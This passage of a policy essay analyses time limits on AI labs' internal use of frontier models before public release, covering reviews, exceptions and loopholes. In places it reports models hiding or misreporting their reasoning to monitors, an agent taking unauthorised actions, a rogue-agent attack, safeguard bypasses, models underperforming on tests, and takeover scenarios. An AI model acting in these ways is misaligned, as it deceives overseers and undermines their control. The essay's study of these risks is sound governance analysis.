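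However, two record scores are weak evidence of a new trend. Epoch AI's trend line predicts 168 for mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174, so Fable 5.2 is at the very edge of the range expected at the old pace. Someone checking on 1 September would have concluded the opposite, because no model in Epoch AI's data had beaten Fable 5 since 9 June.

Models only a few points apart on the index can also differ greatly in one ability. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two months after GPT-5.6 Sol. At the trend rate, the index would rise only 2.3 points in that time, yet only Astra could break into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network.

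The formula probably understates the lead of a lab that uses its private models for research. Epoch AI measures released models, so it could miss faster progress at a lab whose best model speeds up its own work.

### Three generations ahead

Under a long limit, staff can be several models ahead of the public rather than one. Suppose a lab gives its staff a new model every 49 days, the median interval R&D World reported between one lab's public releases, and keeps each one internal for the full 180 days. Staff get model A on day 0, B on day 49, C on day 98 and D on day 147. When the public gets A on day 180, staff are using D and are three models ahead. Staff get E on day 196 and are four models ahead until the public gets B on day 229. This pattern repeats, so staff are four models ahead about two-thirds of the time and three ahead the rest.

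At 14 points a year, each of these generations adds only about 1.9 points. The number of generations still matters, because the lab could use A to help build B, B to help build C and C to help build D before the public had access to A. If outsiders then found a fault in A, such as a hidden loyalty to the lab's executives, three later models might have inherited it.

A 90-day limit would still leave staff two generations ahead for 41 days out of every 49. To keep them from ever being more than one generation ahead, the limit would have to be no longer than the interval between new models, which is 49 days here. A law could achieve this without fixing a number, by requiring a lab to release each model before giving staff the next one. But this rule would set no deadline for a lab that was content with its current model, so the law would also need a maximum number of days.

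### How much time testing and repairs take

A limit can also be too short. Before a release, the lab has to test the model and build its safeguards, outsiders need time to check the lab's conclusions, and the owners of vulnerable software may need time to repair flaws that the model can find.

The outside check can be quick if it aims only for a rough judgement. METR needed ten business days to reach one about Claude Mythos 5.1.

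Repairs can take much longer. R&D World reported that Project Glasswing's roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws in their first month with Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone that month, attackers could have used it to search for the same flaws while the owners were still fixing them.

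The limit can't last until every flaw is fixed, because the next model will find more. A more practical target is an existing repair deadline, such as Project Zero's, which is now 90 days and due to fall to 30. Waiting also protects defenders less once a rival releases a similar model. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.5 matched an early version of Mythos Preview on the AI Security Institute's 32-step attack.

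Mythos Preview would have missed a 90-day deadline by 15 days, even if the launch of Fable 5 counts as its release. A legal deadline might have led Anthropic to put more people on the safeguards sooner, so this doesn't prove that 90 days is too short for such a model. But a lab may need most of the 90 days, even if it hurries, when a model uncovers thousands of serious flaws, which most models don't.

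### The 30-day reviews

The main US proposals for reviewing models before release schedule the review by counting back from a release date that the lab chooses, whereas a release limit runs from the start of internal use. A lab could therefore keep a model to itself for a year and still comply with a 30-day review. This means the proposals help to set a minimum for the limit, but not a maximum.

The White House cut the review period from 90 days to 30 before President Trump signed the executive order on 2 June, as R&D World noted. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May. He rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI czar, David Sacks, raised concerns.

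*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order published in the Federal Register, makes the review voluntary. The review applies only to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency designates using a classified test of hacking ability. Labs can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release the model to "other trusted partners", but they can also offer less time or none.

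The same wording puts the review before partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If partners then needed another 30 days to repair their software, the public would get the model 60 days after the government did. The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* describes the finished framework more simply, as access for up to 30 days before release. Outsiders have had trouble checking which version is right because the White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) described it as unclear which models the framework covered.

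Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, chose the same length for a broader review in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposes a standards body funded mostly by industry and overseen by the federal government, like the body that regulates US stockbrokers. Labs would at first volunteer their models up to 30 days before release for tests covering hacking, biological threats and signs of deception, which the body would update perhaps every quarter. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the US. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The White House was soon reviewing a similar plan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

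Neither the order nor Hassabis's essay explains why 30 days is the right length. Thirty days is about twice as long as METR had with Mythos 5.1, which suggests it is enough for a useful look at a model. But it is shorter than the 44 days METR and Redwood Research took to publish their analysis of the Hugging Face attack, so it may be too short if reviewers find something strange.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) leaves the length of the limit to Congress. Once the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had enough expertise, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the release. If CAISI ran out of time because it lacked staff or hardware, the lab could release the model without penalty.

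That default would stop a slow review from using up a release limit, but it has a serious drawback. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security + Technology, Khan (2026) objects that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded. A simple calculation supports this, using Khan's count of roughly five frontier labs. If each lab submitted a model every 49 days and a review took 30 days, CAISI would have about three reviews under way at any time (5 × 30 ÷ 49). If the labs released models three times as often, it would have about nine, so reviews would be most likely to run late when models were improving fastest.

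Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. Under a release limit, an extension would lengthen both the review and the insiders' lead. At the present pace of 14 points a year, another 30 days would add 1.2 points to that lead, which seems acceptable for finishing a test of a dangerous model. If progress were four times as fast, the extension alone would add 4.6 points, more than the 3.5 points that the limit was meant to allow.

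### When a review no longer fits

The next table shows how faster progress squeezes the time available. The last row uses the pace in Davidson's scenario.

| Pace of progress | Lead under a 90-day limit | Limit that holds the lead to 3.5 points | Time left after a 30-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 3.5 points | 91 days | 61 days |
| Twice as fast | 6.9 points | 46 days | 16 days |
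| Three times as fast | 10.4 points | 30 days | None |
| Four times as fast | 13.8 points | 23 days | 7 days too few |
| Nine times as fast | 31.1 points | 10 days | 20 days too few |

At three times the trend rate, the review takes up the whole limit, and the lab has no time to act on what the reviewers find. If the government's 30 days are followed by another 30 for partners to make repairs, the two periods take up the whole limit at only about one and a half times the trend rate (91 ÷ 60). The record scores from June to November imply a faster pace than that, though they may prove to be due to luck.

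A lab could avoid much of the problem by starting the review before it gives its staff the model. The invented lab gives its staff a model on 12 April 2027. At four times the trend rate, its 23-day limit ends on 5 May, so a 30-day review has to begin by 5 April, a week before the staff get the model but three weeks after the lab's own testers began using it. The reviewers could measure what the model can do before the lab finished its safeguards, and then check the safeguards in the last few days.

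The federal framework might already work in roughly this way, since it reportedly limits employees' access to a model during the government's review. If the limit ran from the model's first use outside the testing team, the review would not count toward it. The lab would lose up to 30 days of research with its new model, which would be something like a short compulsory wait.

If models can do research several times as fast, they can presumably also write tests and fix software faster. But companies still have to install the fixes, and officials still have to decide whether the results are acceptable. These steps will probably take at least a week or two, even with better AI.

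A compulsory wait before research use, such as the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes, would slow progress (reduce g), so any given lead would correspond to a longer limit. If a wait slowed progress from three times the trend rate to twice, the limit for a 3.5-point lead would rise from 30 days to 46.

### Fixed, shrinking and lead-based limits

A law could set a fixed number of days, a number that falls as progress speeds up, or a cap on the lead itself.

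A fixed limit is the easiest to follow and enforce. A lab knows on the first day when it must release the model, and an auditor needs only two dates to check whether it did. But the limit would be right for only one pace of progress, and Congress would probably be slow to revise it.

Under a shrinking limit, the regulator would recalculate the number of days from recent progress. For a 3.5-point target, it would divide 3.5 by the points gained per year and multiply by 365. It could do this every quarter, the schedule Hassabis suggests for updating tests.

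An average of recent progress reacts slowly when progress speeds up. Suppose the regulator uses the average of the past 12 months and progress suddenly triples from 14 points a year to 42. The correct limit is now 30 days. After one quarter, the average has risen only to 21 points a year, so the limit is 61 days and allows a lead of 7 points. After two quarters, the limit is 46 days and allows a lead of 5.3 points. It reaches 30 days only after a full year, and by then a fast-moving lab might no longer need its lead.

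A shorter period would make the limit react faster but also make it erratic. A regulator who looked only at the data from 10 June to 1 September 2026 would have found no progress at the frontier and calculated an infinite limit. The limit would also depend on how progress is measured. According to Epoch AI, the rate of progress around 2024 nearly doubled on its own index but rose by only 40% on METR's time-horizon benchmark, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete. A 90-day limit would have fallen to 48 days using Epoch AI's index and 64 using METR's benchmark. Epoch AI used four measures to look for an acceleration, and a regulator would be wise to use several too, though labs would then argue over how to weight them.

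A cap on the lead fits the rule's purpose best. A lab could keep a model internal for as long as it liked, provided the model scored no more than 3.5 points above the best publicly available one. When progress sped up, the cap would automatically allow a shorter lead in time. It also would not affect a lab that was behind. For example, a rival whose internal model scored 172 had no lead after Fable 5.2 was released, but a limit in days would still require it to release that model.

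But for large improvements, a cap would amount to a time limit of zero days. A lab that improved its model by 5 points, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.2, would break the cap on the first day that staff used it. The lab would have to release the model that day or keep it within the testing team until it was ready for release. If the improvement were only 3 points, the lab could keep the model private until the public had something better.

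The index is also too imprecise for enforcing a cap this small. In the data behind the 14-point trend, the 90% interval around a recent frontier score is about six points wide. If the errors in two scores are independent, the interval around their difference is about 4.2 points either way, so a measured lead of 3.5 points could reflect a true lead of anywhere from zero to nearly 8. Some errors probably affect both scores equally and cancel out, but a lab with a lot of money at stake would still contest the result. A limit in days sets the deadline without this measurement, although the regulator must still check that the released model matches the internal one.

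| Design | What happens if progress triples | What the regulator must measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 90 days | The lead grows from 3.5 to 10.4 points | Two dates | Becomes too lenient |
| Shrinking, from 91 days | The limit falls to 30 days over a year | Two dates and the pace of progress | Reacts late or erratically |
| Cap of 3.5 points | The lead stays capped | The capability of the best internal and public models | Scores are too imprecise, and large improvements break it at once |

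The best choice is probably a fixed maximum that a regulator can shorten. The law could set a limit of 90 days and let the regulator reduce it when several measures all showed that progress had sped up. Each reduction should apply only to models that staff had not yet received, so that no lab's deadline changed after the limit had begun to run. The law should also set a minimum, which could be 30 days if the review had to fit inside the limit and less if the review came first.

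If an internal model scored well above every public one, say by 8 points, a rule could require the lab to report it within days and give outside evaluators access, while leaving the ordinary release deadline unchanged. Measurement error would matter less than if a large lead triggered release, because a lab whose lead was overestimated would only have to file a report and host evaluators.

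## What if a model is unsafe to release when time runs out?

If a model is still unsafe when its time limit ends, an outside body should probably be able to postpone its release, and the lab's staff should be allowed to use it only for safety work until then. Postponement alone would temporarily protect people from misuse, but it would also lengthen the private lead that the limit is supposed to shorten.

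### What a deadline could force out

The most serious objection to a strict release limit is that it could make a lab choose between breaking the law and offering a dangerous model to anyone who pays. For example, a lab's newest model might be able to break into hospital networks or give real help with a biological weapon, and its filters might still fail to block such requests when the limit ends.

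A deadline could also do harm before it arrives. With ten days left, a lab might skip a slow test or settle for a filter it would otherwise have improved. Even a small failure rate in a filter matters, because attackers can keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63), unless the lab notices and closes the account.

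The damage would depend on how the lab released the model. A lab can't recall weights that people have downloaded, but it can switch off an API. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order against Claude Fable 5 arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June, and the company was removing access for all users the same day. API access should therefore satisfy a release duty. Attackers could still use the model until the lab noticed the problem.

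More testing time doesn't guarantee that testers will find a flaw. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Within three days, the government learned of a way round them.

### Anthropic's release pause

In November 2026, Anthropic was holding back models that a time limit might have required it to release. Amodei wrote that the company had recently paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the automated filters that detect dangerous requests. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". He gave no end date. If Anthropic's staff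 had first received one of these models on 1 November, a 90-day limit would require its release by 30 January 2027, even if the classifiers had not improved.

Johnson's article doesn't distinguish this pause from the six-week delay that Amodei announced in the same essay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, explains that the six-week delay postpones the pretraining of Anthropic's next model, mainly to protect its weights and improve its alignment. That delay doesn't widen the gap between internal and public models, because staff don't have the next model either. The release pause widens the gap if staff keep using the finished models. Anthropic limited its staff's access in at least one case. Amodei wrote that the company had delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

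Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This makes it more believable that the pause is about safety. Amodei calls such delays costly, but investors don't seem to have been alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after his announcement.

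Pauses like this may become common. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources said these models were far more powerful than the public ones, and that the most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. The sources are anonymous and the article contains no test results, so it is better evidence of what employees fear than of how dangerous the models are.

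The companies had also debated whether to keep future frontier models internal for good. Under one version, outsiders would benefit only through products for particular fields, such as science and mathematics. That would make the private lead permanent, with safety as the justification.

Keeping a model internal protects the public from criminals who would misuse it, but not from the model's own misbehaviour. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

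### The government restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6

The US government also held back two models in June 2026. It restricted Fable 5 after Amazon researchers bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the resulting order as the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind.

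Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, at least eight, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from models on the market. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work. The government lifted the order after 18 days.

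This account comes from a company defending its product. The government's case is harder to assess because its letter gave no details of the security concern and, as of 12 June, officials had described the bypass to Anthropic only verbally.

Before GPT-5.6 launched, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the model to approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked a US company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June, OpenAI opened the model to around 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that these companies could also use versions with relaxed safeguards.

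OpenAI scheduled the public launch of GPT-5.6 for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. It had been showing the model to officials for a month before the preview, so OpenAI and the government knew what the model could do about six weeks before the public could use it. The request reportedly covered only the launch, so OpenAI's researchers could presumably keep working with the model.

It isn't clear who decided that GPT-5.6 was safe enough to release. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, cites a report that the White House had cleared the launch after technical tests. But in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official denied giving any clearance and said that OpenAI didn't need one. OpenAI accepted the limited preview as a short-term step but objected to making it the long-term default,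 partly because it kept the best tools from people who defend networks.

### The case against holding models back

*Beware delaying public deployment*, the AI Futures Project essay from the same month, opposes this way of making AI safe. It warns of a takeover by an AI, or by a few people using one. In the scenario it describes, a lab first uses a model internally to build a much more capable successor, then releases the successor, which takes over if it wants to and can.

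The essay argues that testing the successor just before its release would probably come too late, because the model that did the research would already have shaped the successor's goals. The successor might also behave well only during testing, outmanoeuvre those who want to hold it back, or escape. Competition would also push the lab to release such a useful model. The essay therefore recommends delaying a release only if the lab also slows its development and internal use of AI.

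The takeover argument depends on the forecast that AI will soon do most AI research. But the essay's simpler point holds without that forecast. If staff keep using and improving a model while the public waits, each day of delay adds to their lead.

The essay's assessment of the risk of misuse by criminals and terrorists depends on the period. According to the essay, delaying release probably reduces this risk over weeks or months, at least for the first models that could help cause a catastrophe, because defenders can prepare while attackers go without the model.

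The essay finds the effect unclear over the medium term. Gradual releases help people understand what models can do and let more defenders use them. If a lab holds back several models and then releases a much stronger one, society has to adjust to the whole improvement at once.

The essay argues that delay is likely to do harm in the long term, which might be only a few years away. It suggests that the worst threats may come from technologies invented by future superintelligences. Protection would then depend more on how well society had handled the arrival of AI than on whether companies had fixed today's software. This is the most speculative of the essay's three judgements, since nobody knows what those technologies would be or whether earlier public access would help people cope with them.

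The essay also said in June that models at the level of Claude Mythos Preview posed little risk of catastrophe. That claim covered only one generation of models and doesn't show that Anthropic could safely release the stronger ones it was holding back in November. The essay accepts that future models may involve a real trade-off.

The essay's main concession is that release speeds up rivals' AI research, so dangerous AI arrives sooner and the leading lab loses some of its lead. A release limit is meant to reduce that lead, so its supporters would count the loss as a benefit unless the leader is much more careful than its rivals. The faster arrival of dangerous AI is harder to count as a benefit. Blocking requests for help with frontier AI research, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, would reduce both effects.

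### Misuse against concentration

How much a delay helps depends on the danger. For hacking, a delay lets software owners fix flaws before attackers get the model, at least until a rival sells something similar. For biological weapons, a 60-day delay would do little to prepare the public, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer.

Filters, by contrast, hinder legitimate users less in biology than in cybersecurity. Relatively few legitimate users are inconvenienced when a model refuses to help grow dangerous pathogens, but a model that refuses to look for software flaws is much less useful to the people who fix them. The essay also notes that refusals can reduce biological risks without hurting defenders.

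A lab could therefore often meet its deadline by releasing the model with a broad block on the dangerous subject. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a minor bypass would be unlikely to reach the most dangerous abilities. Users found this frustrating, but they could use the rest of the model. A broad filter should be the normal answer, with exceptions only for models that would still be too dangerous with one. Anthropic's November pause suggests there will be such models.

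Finding that a model is dangerous doesn't always delay its release for long. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI had introduced new safety practices after finding that its Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within about three weeks.

A single 60-day exception to a 90-day limit would add 2.3 points to the insiders' lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, if progress continued at 14 points a year. That seems worth accepting to prevent a wave of attacks on hospitals. But if every new model received the same exception, the limit would effectively be 150 days, and the lead would be 5.8 points instead of 3.5.

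### One dangerous model, four exceptions

Suppose the model the invented lab gave its staff on 12 April 2027 can break into well-defended company networks that no public model can enter. Its 90-day limit ends on 11 July. In early July, testers find an easy way past the hacking filter, and the lab expects to need until 9 September to build a better one. The table shows how four exceptions would work.

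| Exception | What happens on 11 July | What staff may do with the model while the public waits | Who gains if the exception becomes routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension from an outside body | The body postpones the release to 9 September | Anything | The lab's insiders, and officials who can use the model |
| Defenders first | Software makers and network owners get the model without the hacking filter | Anything | Large companies on the list |
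| Named-party access in place of release | Auditors, rival labs and legislators get the model, and the public never does | Anything | The named parties and the lab |
| Matching rule | The lab may keep the model private | Safety work only | Rival labs, especially those outside the law's reach |

**An extension** requires someone to decide whether the danger is real. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported Amodei's argument that a model's release should be "blocked or reversed" if the model does not meet high safety standards. Anthropic objected to the Fable order, arguing that the process should be set out in law, transparent and based on technical facts.

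A draft framework that Anthropic is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners could supply part of the test. It scores a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could use it in a real attack and how easily others could find it. The Fable bypass would score low on added ability, because weaker models could do the same things. The invented model's bypass would score high because it gives users an ability that no public model has, so the body would have good reason to grant the 60 days.

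If extensions became routine, the lab's insiders would gain the most. The lab would lose sales during the delay, but its researchers would keep their private use of the model. A lab that expected more time would also have less reason to assign people to work on the filter early.

The officials who grant extensions might also gain from them. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, the administration believed the staggered launch would let intelligence agencies identify threats before hostile users got the model. That is a reasonable aim, but an agency that hacks foreign networks would also benefit if few others had such a model. A body that can't use the model in its own operations should therefore decide whether to grant extensions.

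The law must also set a default for when the body doesn't answer in time. Until the body decides, the lab should keep the model private and let staff use it only for safety work. This would be better than automatic release, which would be reckless for a model like this one, or an automatic extension, which would reward the lab for the body's delay.

**Giving defenders access first** would let software makers and network owners use the invented model for 60 days before the public could. Giving them access in April, when staff got the model, would be better because they would have 90 days for repairs, which might make an exception unnecessary. Either way, the head start helps only organisations that install the repairs.

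Someone also has to choose which defenders get access. On 26 June, while the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was still in force, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including foreign ones. A hospital abroad may run the same vulnerable software as one in the US, so a list drawn up for national security can leave out people who need the model just as much.

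If early access for defenders became routine, large companies on the list would get safer networks. They would also get a better tool for programming and research before their smaller competitors did, unless the lab strictly limited them to defensive work. That advantage would give them a reason to lobby for longer periods of exclusive access.

*Beware delaying public deployment* considers a permanent version of this exception, in which labs never release their best models and defenders always have stronger models than attackers. The paper says this could be the best strategy against near- and medium-term misuse. But it would be expensive and require great discipline, and people might be less prepared if a much stronger model later reached the public all at once.

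**Giving access to named parties instead of releasing the model** is meant to keep a check on the lab. With the hypothetical model, rival labs could match some of its research, auditors could look for hidden loyalties, and legislators could see what it can do. The lab would have only a few outside accounts to monitor for attacks. But the essay estimates that limited access loses most of the benefits of public release, because it does little for broad awareness and understanding of AI.

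The named parties would benefit if this arrangement became routine, so they might stop acting as a check. A rival lab with exclusive access to everyone else's best models has little reason to complain when another model stays private. The law should therefore set an end date for the arrangement. It should also name the recipients, including legislators from opposing parties, because a lab could pick people who were unlikely to object.

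### The matching rule

**The matching rule** would let a lab withhold a dangerous model, but its staff could use the model only for safety work. The rule follows from the essay's recommendation not to delay release without also slowing internal use. After 11 July, the invented lab's staff could use the model to test filters, study its behaviour and repair software, but not to design a successor or plan how to beat a competitor.

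Their other research would continue with an older model. If the new model would have made that research 1.5 times as fast, the 60-day restriction would set the lab back 20 days (60 × (1 − 1/1.5)). The lab would therefore have a reason to finish the filter quickly and less to gain from exaggerating the danger.

A restriction on that model alone would be easy to get around. Suppose the lab gives its staff a new model every 49 days. When the first model's 90-day limit ended on 11 July, staff would already have had the next model for 41 days, and its own limit would not end until 29 August. They would lose only a model they had already replaced. Even if none of the lab's models were ever safe to release, staff would always have a newer one they could use freely. The restriction should therefore also cover every later model that is at least as dangerous in the same way, until the lab has a filter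 that works.

Restricting vetted employees does nothing to stop criminals, which is a fair objection. The reason to restrict them anyway is that the lab's private lead is also a danger, and the public shouldn't bear the whole burden of a delay while insiders benefit from it.

Safety work with a hacking model would be hard to tell apart from hacking, as it would be under a compulsory wait, so outsiders would have to read the records of what staff asked the model to do. Anthropic already hosts evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture with employee-like access, according to Johnson. Evaluators like these could read the records.

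If labs often had to restrict their models in this way, their less careful rivals would gain. A lab that admitted a problem would lose its best research tool, while a lab that called its model safe and released it could use it for anything. Labs would then have a reason to play down danger instead of exaggerating it. The outside body should therefore be able to reject a lab's claim that a model is safe, as well as a claim that it is dangerous. The body would have no power over foreign labs, which could keep using equally dangerous models for research.

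The exceptions would work best together. For the invented model, the body could grant an extension to 9 September on condition that staff did only safety work and that defenders got access immediately. The lab would then lose research time each day it delayed, while network owners made repairs.

Even this combination assumes that the lab can control its model. If the invented model had attacked outside networks on its own, safety work inside the lab could be dangerous too, and more outside users would add to the risk. The essay suggests that a model too dangerous to use internally or publicly might also be too dangerous to train, because it could escape or persuade people to deploy it. The outside body would therefore need the power to stop all internal use, and the release deadline would have to be suspended until someone could show that the model was under control.

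## How could a lab evade the limit, and what would catch it?

A lab could evade a release limit by keeping its model in permanent testing, releasing a weaker copy, or charging more than outsiders can afford. Careful drafting would close most of these loopholes, though it would usually place some burden on honest labs. Preventing the rest would require people inside the lab who can read its records, and fines far larger than those in current state laws.

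### Keeping the clock from running out

If the clock starts only when a lab declares a model finished, the lab can avoid the deadline by calling the model a preview indefinitely. Starting the clock when anyone outside the testing team first uses the model, with a cap on chip-hours as a backstop, prevents this. But it also puts deadlines on rough models. A lab that let 200 engineers try an early version for a week would start its 90-day clock, so it might ask fewer people for early feedback. The law could pause the clock whenever only testers have the model, as long as the count later resumes where it left off. If the count reset to zero, the lab could avoid the deadline by withdrawing the model for one weekend every three months.

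A lab could also evade the limit by claiming an exemption for research. Kwon and Casper warn that existing rules leave the boundary between exempt research and ordinary working use unclear, and a frontier lab can describe nearly everything its staff do as research. Limiting the exemption by number of users and computing power would be safer than limiting it by purpose. Some exemption is necessary, because safety researchers sometimes train a model to misbehave in order to study it, and nobody would gain from forcing a lab to release that model. But a tight cap would rule out some large safety experiments.

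If the duty applied only to models still in use when the 90 days ended, a lab could also avoid it by replacing each model just before its deadline. The invented lab, which gave its staff a model on 12 April 2027, could retire it on 10 July, a day early, and give them a better one the same day. It would then retire that model on 7 October, a day before its limit ended. By repeating this, the lab could always have a frontier model for its staff without ever releasing one to the public.

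To prevent this, the duty to release a model should begin on the first day the lab uses it and continue after the lab retires it. A lab that gave its staff a new model every 49 days would then have to release seven or more models a year, including some it had already stopped using. The law could reduce that burden by letting the release of a newer model count for its predecessors, if tests showed that it was at least as good.

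### Weaker copies and low test scores

An equivalence test compares the public model with the internal one only on the day of the test. A lab could pass and then quietly switch its customers to a cheaper version. Auditors could catch this by opening ordinary customer accounts and repeating the tests without warning. These repeat tests would cost money and cause disputes with honest labs, which often change a public model for good reasons, such as blocking a newly discovered misuse.

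The measured gap would also shrink if the internal model did badly on its tests because the lab had trained it to or the model was hiding its ability. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this. They could train a copy of the model further on AI research tasks, which should bring out hidden ability. They could also have AI auditors search the lab's research for signs that it had taught the model to underperform. These checks would require much more access than an ordinary test, including a copy of the model that auditors could modify.

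A simpler rule would count the best score anyone at the lab had ever recorded for the model, so a poor result on test day would not help the lab evade the limit. But a lucky high score would then count against an honest lab, and labs might respond by testing less.

### Access in name only

If the law requires only that a lab offer its model for sale, the lab could charge a hundred times the usual price or allow each customer only a few requests a day. A regulator could cap the price at a multiple of the model's running cost, but it would then need the lab's audited costs and would be setting prices in a market that changes every few weeks.

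A rule about how much computing power outsiders get might be easier to enforce. The AI Futures Project suggests slowing AI research by making labs devote a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 70%, to serving outside customers. A release law could adapt this idea by requiring a lab to offer outsiders as much computing power for the new model as its staff use. If staff used 20,000 chips to run the model, the lab would have to reserve another 20,000 for customers. Some of those chips might otherwise have gone to safety research, and some would sit idle if few customers wanted the model.

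If the duty is to share with named parties, a lab could pick a friendly one, such as an investor or a supplier. Anthropic's rules for its own evaluators would be a good starting definition of an outsider. Evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). But that test would exclude some of the organisations best able to use a model, such as Google, which competes with Anthropic and has also invested in it. The law could make an exception for direct competitors and have the regulator choose the other recipients.

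### Affiliates, contractors and other countries

A limit on use within one organisation gives a lab a reason to move the use elsewhere. A subsidiary could run the model, or staff could use it over the internet while it runs in a foreign data centre. Kwon and Casper point out that New York's law applies only within New York. A national law could treat a whole corporate group as one organisation and cover every model the group uses anywhere, as a condition of selling AI in the US. If another country forbade the release, a lab could be unable to obey both laws. A foreign lab with few American customers might leave the US market.

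Contractors could also use a model on a lab's behalf. The AI Futures Project describes how an outside company could use a lab's AI to produce training data, grade the results and send them back. It proposes that labs agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on records of what customers do with their models. The second promise would stop honest labs from learning from their customers, which is an ordinary way to improve a product. A narrower rule in a release law could count a contractor's work for the lab as the lab's own use.

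A lab may also be able to choose which of its promises the law can enforce, because the state laws punish it for breaking a safety framework that it writes itself. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a criticism from Nathan Calvin, an AI-safety advocate, that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Even if he is right, a release deadline belongs in the law itself, where a lab can't rewrite it, although this also makes the deadline slower to correct if it proves unworkable.

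### Exaggerated danger

An exception for dangerous models gives a lab a reason to make its model look dangerous. The lab could report what the model does with no filters, or describe a way to bypass a filter without mentioning that older models can do the same things. The matching rule would remove most of this incentive, but honest labs would also lose research time.

The law could require a lab to repeat each alarming test on the best public models before it asks for a postponement. Anthropic did something similar for the opposite purpose, to argue that a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave attackers nothing new. The extra tests would cost little. Officials could also grant postponements only 30 days at a time, which would make a false claim harder to sustain but take more of their time.

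### What the lab keeps

The AI Futures Project warns that labs facing a pause in training might generate data early and store it. Under a release limit, a lab could spend 90 days using its model to generate training data, release the model on time, and then train a successor on data that rivals would need months to reproduce.

One remedy is to treat training on a model's output as use of that model. During a waiting period, a lab then couldn't use the new model's data for AI research, just as it couldn't use the model itself. A lab that postponed a release for safety reasons couldn't train a successor on the withheld model's data either. Labs would have to label the source of every dataset, and auditors would have to check the labels. But this remedy does nothing once a lab has released its model on time, because its researchers may then use both the model and the data. To remove that advantage,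 the law would have to make the lab publish the data too, and the lab could then demand compensation for a lost trade secret.

Research findings are even harder to deal with, because an engineer can't forget a better training method that a model suggested. Only a shorter limit reduces how much of this knowledge builds up in private.

### What a lab's records can prove

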